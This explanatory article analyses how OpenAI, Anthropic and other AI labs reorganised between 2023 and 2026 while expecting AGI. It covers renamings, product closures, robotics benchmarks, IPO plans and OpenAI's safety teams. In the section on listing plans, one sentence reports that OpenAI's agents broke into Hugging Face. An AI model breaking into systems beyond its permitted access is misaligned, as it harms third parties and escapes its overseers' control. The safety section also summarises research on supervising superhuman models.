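# How the leading AI labs reorganise as they expect artificial general intelligence

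## What the labs are, and how a reorganisation can show what they expect

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Between 2023 and late 2026 the best-known labs reorganised repeatedly, renaming divisions, moving teams between managers, creating new posts and rewriting their legal charters. Their leaders often said one reason was the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. What a company does with its staff and money may reveal its leaders' expectations better than their speeches do, but companies also make many of the same changes for ordinary business reasons.

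### The companies and their parts

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2021, a group of its former researchers, who doubted that it would develop AI safely, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google formed its AI division, Google DeepMind, in 2023 by merging two research groups. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, hold stakes in other labs and train their own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

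Most labs have the same kinds of teams. Researchers design and train the models. A compute group obtains and runs the chips, data centres and power that training needs, and a product group turns the models into things people pay for. Safety teams find, measure and reduce the harm a model could do, including harm from its own conduct. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Policy staff deal with governments.

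In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a letter in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, divided the company into Research, Compute and Applications. Fidji Simo came from the grocery-delivery company Instacart to run Applications, which OpenAI later renamed AGI Deployment, while research, compute and safety continued to report to Altman. At Anthropic, separate executives head product, compute, science, security and policy, according to a survey of its leadership by Observer (2026). A team's reporting line is the chain of managers between it and the chief executive. Reporting lines matter because each manager in the chain can settle a dispute over staff, chips or a release date before it reaches the chief executive.

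Altman's letter also shows how hard such announcements are to interpret. He said the new post was needed because of growth, as research, products and data centres had each become large enough that it could be a big company of its own. Any company growing that fast might have hired a second senior executive, whatever it expected of AI. But he closed by calling OpenAI "the superintelligence company we aim to be", where superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

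### What each lab means by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is based on economic performance, and it leaves open who decides which work counts as economically valuable.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind preferred a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Higher grades require it to outperform 90%, 99% and finally 100% of skilled adults. Two people who agree about what a system does can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived if they have different grades in mind.

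Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he used "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. This standard is well above the ability of the median skilled adult. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that he had no short definition of AGI. Since 2025 he has spoken mostly of "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each user pursue their own goals.

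### When their leaders expect it

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. By July 2026 he claimed that AI had reached the singularity, the point at which its progress can no longer be predicted in the ordinary way (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On 1 December he told a conference that progress had sped up in 2026 and would speed up again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

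Anthropic gave the most precise date. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that AI may be close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors without people. Demis Hassabis, who has since stepped aside as chief executive of Google DeepMind to work on AGI, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in January 2026 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, without naming a year.

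Researchers outside these companies' leadership have predicted later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The survey predates the progress of 2025 and 2026, so its dates may well be too late. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions is a reason to distrust any single date, including those from the labs' chief executives, who also have an interest in attracting investors and recruiting researchers.

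### What the public can see

Company posts are the easiest evidence to find. They show that a change took place and what reason the company gave, but they are poor evidence of the real reason. Even their timing can mislead. For example, Altman wrote that a leak had forced him to announce Simo's appointment weeks early.

Leaked memos come closer to what managers tell their own staff, although executives at these companies know that their memos leak, and reporters usually print only fragments. On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees to plan six months ahead instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. An executive who expected AGI within two years might well write that, but so would one who wanted sales to rise before a share listing. Brockman's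 main subject was revenue, which he made the company's leading measure, ahead of weekly users. The quotation alone is not enough to tell whether he also expected AGI that soon.

A job advertisement shows that a manager won approval to recruit, and it often describes the work in more detail than a press release would. It does not show whether anybody took the job, or how much money and computing power came with it. Staffing figures are better for tracking people who have actually moved, but they reveal little about what those people work on. Observer put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, but that total does not show how many worked on safety.

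People who resign from a lab can describe it from the inside. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to the website The State of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had left in February with a warning of his own. A resignation is good evidence of what the person believed but weaker evidence of what the company believes, because colleagues who think the worry is overblown have no reason to quit and publish a letter. Coxon was not the only one worried, though. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

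A company that sells shares to the public must also publish a prospectus, and US law makes it liable for false statements there, so the figures deserve unusual weight. The opinions deserve less, since no court could hold Anthropic's founders to a statement like the one in their prospectus's opening letter that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Warnings about risk don't prove much either, because lawyers include them to protect the company from later suits.

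### Cheap acts and costly ones

Economists have a standard approach to such evidence, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. He argued that an employer can infer something about an applicant from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, provided that the degree is harder to get for people who lack the ability the employer wants. An observer can infer nothing about someone from an act that is equally hard for everyone.

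A lab can easily rename a division, whether it expects AGI or only wants to sound as if it does. Closing a product, however, means losing customers and income, and an executive who gives up a powerful post may not get it back. A lab whose leaders do not expect AGI has less reason to accept such losses.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the method. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that the expectation of AGI drives a lab's decisions. The observer estimates how likely an act would be if that were true and how likely if it were false, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first to the second. If a new name is 30% likely when the expectation drives decisions and 20% likely when it does not, the ratio is 1.5. The odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%. If an act that requires a sacrifice is 30% likely in the first case and 5% likely in the second,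 the ratio is 6, and the probability rises from 50% to about 86%.

| Act (invented numbers) | Likely if AGI drives the lab | Likely if it does not | Ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Costly act, few other reasons for it | 30% | 5% | 6 | about 86% |
| Costly act, good business reason for it | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | about 55% |

In the last row the lab gives up just as much, but a lab not expecting AGI would have done the same almost as readily, perhaps because the product was losing money. The act is then weaker evidence than the new name. A sacrifice is evidence that a lab expects AGI only to the extent that the lab would not have made it for other reasons. The starting probability also matters. An observer who begins at 20% reaches only 27% after the new name and 60% after the act in the second row. The ratios can be multiplied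 only when the acts are independent. A new name and a new post decided at the same meeting are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

It is hard to verify how much a lab has really given up. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its makers intend. OpenAI wrote the same day that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and both decisions look like significant sacrifices. But the only evidence of what each company gave up is its own account,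 and a lab can fear what its next model will do without believing that the model will be AGI.

### Other reasons to reorganise

Five rival explanations, reasons other than expecting AGI, come up repeatedly.

- A planned share listing. Investors want clear divisions, experienced executives and rising sales, so a company tidies itself up beforehand. Observer tied Anthropic's reshuffle of early 2026 to its coming listing. The sign to look for is change that clusters before a filing and favours the parts that earn money.
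- Competition. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. A lab that has fallen behind will move people to wherever its rival is winning.
- Scarce compute. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, spoke in November 2026 of a "shortage of compute", in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. When chips are short, a lab may close a product simply because another would earn more from the same machines.
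- Lost staff. Someone has to take over the teams of an executive who leaves. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, drew on reporting by The Verge to show Brockman's responsibilities growing with each departure that year. In such a case the new structure may reflect who was left more than any plan.
- Imitation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty copy others that seem successful. If one lab names a division for superintelligence and others follow within months, the later names say little about what the later labs believe.

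These reasons overlap with each other and with the expectation of AGI. Div Garg, who runs a start-up called AGI, Inc., told Observer that Anthropic was preparing for tougher commercial competition "probably regardless of IPO timing". A listing can also help fund the pursuit of AGI. Primack (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the labs' spending has exceeded even their very large revenues, and a company that believes AGI is near has an extra reason to raise money quickly.

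### The listing plans, as of December 2026

Anthropic is now a public company. It sent a confidential draft of its registration papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, as it announced that day, and filed publicly on 26 October. It sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

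Press reports give different totals because they count different sales. The initial offering, including shares sold by the founders, came to about $81 billion. Extra shares that the underwriting banks could choose to buy brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). WKNO's figure of more than $107 billion excludes those extra shares but includes $26 billion of private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The share price fell about 10% on the second day and at one point dropped below $83, but by 3 December it was 45% above $83.

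OpenAI has not yet listed its shares but intends to in 2027. It has also filed confidentially. Primack placed the filing a few weeks before Anthropic's, while Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) dated it to June. Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and told Fortune that it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ma also cited a New York Times report from June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, with the uneven start of SpaceX's shares as a leading consideration. That report came before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, which brought safety to the front of the news.

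OpenAI's need for money has since become more pressing. Hindustan Times reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Constantin reported that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026 and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, though the company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Brockman's memo followed on 3 December and gave the coming listing as its reason.

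Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public companies for many years, so preparation for a first listing can't explain changes there. xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed in June 2026. Preparation for a listing can explain changes at OpenAI, at Anthropic before 19 November and perhaps at xAI before June.

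## OpenAI: the product division renamed AGI Deployment

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the division that sells ChatGPT and its other products "AGI Deployment". Between then and November the company closed its video app, broke up two specialist research teams, and put its president, Greg Brockman, in charge of products as well as data centres. Its leaders justified several of these changes by arguing that one general model would soon do the work of many specialised ones. But OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a quarter, trying to win Anthropic's business customers and preparing to sell shares, and the division's head went on sick leave within weeks of the renaming.

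### From Applications to AGI Deployment

In May 2025, OpenAI announced an Applications division that brought together existing business and operations teams, which Altman called the "traditional" functions of a company. Simo, its new head, had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. Altman said he would focus more on research, compute and safety.

Ten months later Altman changed his own job again. He told staff he would give up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information, a technology news site. He also announced that OpenAI had finished initial development of a model codenamed Spud. He expected a "very strong model" within weeks that could "really accelerate the economy", and wrote that things were moving faster than many at the company had expected, according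 to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Simo's organisation would now be called AGI Deployment.

In the AI industry, deployment means making a model available to users, so the new name suggested that the division would soon be giving people AGI. But Simo still ran it, there is no sign that its teams or products changed with the name, and the renaming itself took almost no effort. Altman's new duties are harder to interpret. A chief executive who believed that AGI mainly required more chips and power would focus on securing both, but OpenAI was also spending far more than it earned, so Altman would have had to raise money whatever he expected of the next model.

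### The closing of Sora and OpenAI for Science

In the same memo Altman closed the Sora app, which made videos from written descriptions. Employees had complained that it drained computing power while the company was competing with Anthropic and Google, The Information reported. Walt Disney then abandoned a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, part of a Sora licensing deal the two companies had struck in December.

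OpenAI gave up fairly little by closing an app that its own staff complained about, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company believes. It lost $1 billion from Disney, but it had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Indian Express (2026). Disney's money would have added less than 1% to the amount raised.

Brockman gave a fuller reason in April, in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that Sora's models were on a different branch of the AI research "tech tree" from the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI built them very differently, and that limited compute made it hard to pursue both. He wanted to put two applications first, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and said that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those. He considered the debate about how far text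 models could go to be settled: "it is going to go to AGI". He added that OpenAI could keep its image generator because it uses the same GPT architecture as the text models.

This is better evidence about AGI than the new name is, because Brockman was describing a rule for choosing what to close. He ranked products by whether they belonged to the line of research he expected to reach AGI, whereas a company that only wanted to cut its losses would rank them by what they earn and cost. But the two rules often lead to the same decision. Image generation was also very popular, as he acknowledged, and Sora used a lot of scarce computing power.

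His rule doesn't explain everything that OpenAI stopped, either. The company shelved Instant Checkout, a shopping feature, and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, The Indian Express reported, and neither seems to have needed a separate branch of research. Simo's reason explains these decisions better. In March she had told staff to focus on the core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*.

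OpenAI for Science, an internal research group, had built Prism, a platform meant to speed up scientific discovery. On 17 April its head, Kevin Weil, announced that he was leaving and that "other research teams" would absorb the group. He still supported the company's goal, writing that faster science would be one of the best outcomes of "our push to AGI". Bill Peebles, the researcher behind Sora, resigned the same day. He wrote that a research lab can thrive in the long term only by "cultivating entropy", which can be read as a protest against putting everything into one line of work.

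Days earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model designed for biochemistry and drug discovery. The launch suggests that OpenAI broke up its science group because it wanted fewer separate teams, rather than because it thought specialised models were pointless.

### Three decisions about robotics

OpenAI's first robotics team is best known for the robotic hand it showed in October 2019. The hand could unscramble a Rubik's Cube in 20% to 60% of attempts, using a model with 13,000 years of accumulated practice. OpenAI ended the work a year later. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later explained that robotics offered too little training data. He said a robotics company would have carried on, but for a company that wanted AGI "there was some component missing" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, 2021).

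OpenAI restarted its robotics work in 2024. The new group was about two months old when Forbes reported on it in May, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that the goal this time was to build general-purpose robots that would speed up progress towards AGI. OpenAI also worked with Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots, until Figure decided in February 2025 to develop its own AI. After the Sora app closed, its team joined the world-simulation research programme from which the robotics team had grown. Video research is relevant to robotics because a model that generates realistic video must have learned something about how objects move. Brockman told Kantrowitz in April that OpenAI was continuing its Sora research for robotics.

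By November OpenAI had dissolved the separate team and moved its researchers into the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff joined Brockman's organisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which drew on a report in Fortune. A spokeswoman said that at the start of the year researchers had thought models like Sora were the best route to useful robots, but that general models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had since turned out to be directly usable for robotics.

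OpenAI denied that it was retreating. It is still developing a humanoid robot, and Altman hopes to show it in public in 2027. But OpenAI had reserved a booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week, and Fortune's reporter found it empty, without even a logo.

People at OpenAI have cited AGI, or the general models they expect to lead to it, as a reason to leave robotics, to return to it, and to dissolve the team that returned. Each decision may have been sensible at the time, since the technology changed a great deal in six years. But if AGI can be a reason both to open and to close a robotics team, neither decision is much evidence of how soon OpenAI expects AGI.

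### Can a general model replace the specialists?

Most specialised robot models learn from recordings of robots at work how to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Such recordings are scarce, whereas text, images and code are plentiful. If a general model trained mostly on the plentiful material can control a robot when simply asked to, every improvement to that model may also improve the robot. OpenAI would then gain more by spending its chips on the general model than on a separate one for robots, and its robotics researchers would be more useful working alongside the people who train the general model. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted the decision this way, telling Fortune that OpenAI seems to regard robotics no longer as a special problem but as another application of general intelligence, like tools for programmers or lawyers.

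Researchers at Nvidia tested whether a general model can do this in RoboLab-120, a simulation of a robot handling objects. They gave Astra instructions but no further training on robot data. Astra worked through a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in one version of the test and controlled the robot more directly in the other. In both versions it beat the best specialised model on the public leaderboard, although the Nvidia team had not run that model itself, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The two specialised models that the team did run succeeded in 36.8% and 28.0% of attempts.

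Other researchers have run similar tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also used RoboLab, with a standard budget and one ten times as large. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports 2,100 trials on another benchmark, RoboDojo, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) covers five benchmarks.

| Simulated test | Astra's success rate | Comparison | Source |
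|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, through Codex | 74.8% | 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard | unwire.hk |
| RoboLab, direct control | 66.3% | 51.0%, as above | unwire.hk |
| RoboLab, standard budget | 57.1% | 42.9% for the best specialised model listed | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| RoboLab, ten times the budget | 69.2% | 42.9%, as above | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
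| RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tasks | 76.0% | highest of the methods shown | *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* |
| RoboDojo | 22.5% | above all 40 public robot models | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* |

These results are remarkable for a model that OpenAI did not sell as a robot controller, but they also show that much remains to be done. Astra led on RoboDojo while failing more than three-quarters of its attempts, and it held first place only briefly, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reports a success rate of only 19% on one of its other benchmarks.

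Speed and cost are bigger obstacles. In Nvidia's test, each success through Codex cost about $36.40. Direct control cost $1.96 per success, but Astra took 18.6 seconds per decision on average, while the specialised models took milliseconds. A robot that is losing its grip on a glass can't wait 18 seconds. Astra also runs on remote servers, so the robot needs a constant connection. For these reasons, Shi still sees a use for small specialised models that run on the robot's own computer. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) supports this view. In several of its object-handling experiments, Astra did better when it worked with specialised controllers than when it generated all the commands itself.

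General models are improving quickly, though. On 25 November Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test of nine language models on a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, while the original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored 46.1, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. This kind of improvement would follow from OpenAI's argument, but the scores do not show whether it came from general progress or from extra training on robot tasks. The test also showed a basic weakness in grasping, as none of the nine models got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.

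Laurente-Ticong also described an experiment by another group, Robocurve, in which Astra had to make physical robot arms stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average cost of $164.34 per attempt. With better software and the same model, it succeeded in all 10, at an average of $12.72. This seems to support keeping robotics engineers, because their kind of work made more difference than a better model might have. However, Robocurve developed the new software with Codex, and the case for a separate team becomes weaker if general models can also write the software that robots need.

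A better language model does not remove the advantage robotics companies have from robots already working in factories. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the start-up Walden Robotics, pointed out that these robots produce data about real tasks. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that success in simulation is a poor substitute for that experience.

OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. The order of events supports it. Astra came out on 3 September, outside researchers soon found that it could control robots, and the reorganisation became public in mid-November. However, someone could easily believe that a general model will be good enough for robots and still think that AGI is twenty years away.

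### Brockman takes over

Simo went on medical leave in early April 2026, initially for several weeks, after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that disturbs heart rate and blood circulation. Brockman took over the product organisation, and three other executives divided business and operations between them. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to "special projects" under Altman, including a joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. The head of marketing, Kate Rouch, stepped down to recover from cancer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) presented these moves as a major leadership change before a possible listing.

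In May OpenAI made Brockman's control of product strategy official. The company said that Simo had worked on the new arrangement and that it still expected her to return, Mint reported. Brockman told staff that OpenAI was consolidating its product work for an "agentic future", in which AI systems use tools to carry out long tasks, and "to win across both consumer and enterprise". He put Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, in charge of the core product team and a planned "super app" that would combine Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's web browser. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to business products, and Ashley Alexander took over consumer products.

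Brockman gave the central job to the head of the coding tool rather than the head of ChatGPT, by far the company's best-known product. Anthropic had been winning business customers with its own coding agent, Claude Code.

Simo became a part-time adviser in July instead of coming back, and Brockman kept her product responsibilities, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). Lightcap and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had taken over most of his work, both left in August, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti to leave role and become adviser*.

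The people who ran the data centres changed too. Chris Malone, who headed them, left in August after OpenAI had divided his work among three other managers. He was the fourteenth senior person to leave in 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, which built on a count by Business Insider. In October Sachin Katti, the head of infrastructure and compute, announced he would leave on 15 November. His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, reports to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026).

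In 2025 Altman said that compute would report to him. He later divided the company into three parts, and by the end of 2026 Brockman ran two of them. Brockman can now settle disagreements about chips between product teams and the compute group, which may help OpenAI concentrate its computing power as he proposed in April. The arrangement grew out of an illness and a series of departures, and nobody seems to have planned it from the start.

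### What happened to the name

OpenAI appears to have stopped using the name AGI Deployment, although it did not announce this. In May, The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* still gave Simo's title as CEO for AGI Deployment. In July, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) called her the applications chief, while dpa-AFX called her the head of product and business. By November, Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* referred to an "applied organization" under Brockman, and unwire.hk called the division Applied.

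This evidence is not conclusive. Journalists often prefer a plain description to an official title, and the November articles all drew on the same Fortune report, so they count as one source. OpenAI may still use the name internally. But if it had wanted to tell the public that it was deploying AGI, it would probably have corrected the journalists.

The timing is odd, because the division was losing its name at about the time Brockman, who was in charge of deploying OpenAI's models, was becoming more confident about AGI. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which quoted Axios. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is hard to reconcile with the definition in OpenAI's charter.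 Tech Trenches noted that the launch materials did not include results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the closest thing it has to a test of that definition. Whatever Brockman meant by AGI, an outsider who relied on the division's name would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what he believed.

### Weighing the reasons

Simo's illness explains why Brockman took over products, but not why Altman renamed her division and closed Sora. She was still at work when he did both, and she had herself told staff to give up side quests. Her illness had nothing to do with the robotics decision either.

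OpenAI's finances explain more. Its operating loss in the most recent quarter was $10.9 billion, according to press reports that Infobae cited. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*. Losing about as much as it takes in gives OpenAI a strong reason to close an expensive video app. But the robotics decision probably saved little on salaries, because OpenAI moved the staff to other teams and kept its humanoid project. Any large saving would have to come from no longer training separate models for robots.

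The planned listing does not seem to have set the pace of OpenAI's reorganisation, which continued after the company postponed the listing to 2027. The listing may still have been one reason to reorganise, since The Decoder reported in May that OpenAI wanted a simpler range of products before going public.

Competition with Anthropic explains more of the reorganisation than any other factor. It accounts for the emphasis on coding and business customers, Sottiaux's promotion, and the pressure to take computing power away from Sora. A company losing customers to Claude Code might well have made the same choices even if it didn't expect AGI.

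The expectation of AGI helps mainly to explain which research OpenAI kept. Brockman could have defended closing Sora on cost alone, but he argued that the GPT models would lead to AGI and that OpenAI should put its limited compute into them. He was speaking publicly, to an audience that included potential investors, so his words deserve some suspicion. But OpenAI later acted on a similar argument in robotics, giving up a research plan it had defended only months before. The humanoid robot that Altman hopes to show in 2027 may indicate how far the company believes this argument. If a general model controls the robot, OpenAI will have followed the reasoning it gave in November. If the robot depends on a specialised model that OpenAI had to train separately, the company will still have needed the kind of work that a separate team once did.

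## OpenAI: who the safety teams report to

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that it had created to prepare for AGI or superintelligence. Altman directly oversaw the company's other safety staff at the start of 2026, but by July the head of safety reported to him through two research executives. OpenAI said it made this change because it now trains and releases models so quickly that safety staff need to be involved from the beginning. Critics worry that researchers now have authority over the people who are supposed to tell them when to stop.

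### Superalignment and its promised compute

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had replaced his division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed whether new models could enable catastrophic harm, and Superalignment focused on future superintelligence.

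Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment research. Developers train current models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but this stops working when the answers are too complicated for people to judge. The team had four years to find a method that would still work for superintelligence, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade.

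Its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), used a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The team trained GPT-4 on often-wrong labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model. On language tasks it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers had adjusted the training to favour its own confident answers over the weaker model's. The result was encouraging, but GPT-4 still fell short of what it could do with correct labels, and a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

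When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the work 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. Whether it kept the promise is disputed. In May 2024 Fortune cited about six people familiar with the team, who said its share never came close to 20% and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that month that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. In August Altman instead described the promise as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

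The two versions could require very different amounts of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year, reaching 800 by July 2026. A fixed 20 units would fall from a fifth of the total to 2.5%. A fifth of all compute would by then be 160 units, although under Altman's wording OpenAI could count any safety work towards it, including routine work on products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it met either version.

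OpenAI sacrificed very little by promising to give up a fifth of its chips, and the promise probably helped it recruit researchers. Actually giving up the chips would have been a real sacrifice, and good evidence that its leaders expected superintelligence soon.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Some of their staff moved to other OpenAI teams, where they could continue similar projects. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment research but left for Anthropic that August.

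### How many safety researchers left

The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. He told Goldman in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. Those who had gone included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had twelve authors, and at least five of them had left, counting Sutskever and Leike.

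The count is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. It follows a particular group of people, so it seems to leave out anyone OpenAI had hired since. It also excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products. But the named departures make a large loss easy to believe. Kokotajlo saw people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

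An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Other researchers thought the departures mattered less. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, for example, thought that AGI was decades away and that fears of it were exaggerated.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely and work on AI policy from outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI closed the team. Its economic researchers joined the company's new chief economist, and its other members joined other teams.

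Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team, Mission Alignment. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said the same day that she was leaving. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had disbanded the team by February 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", a post he held until July.

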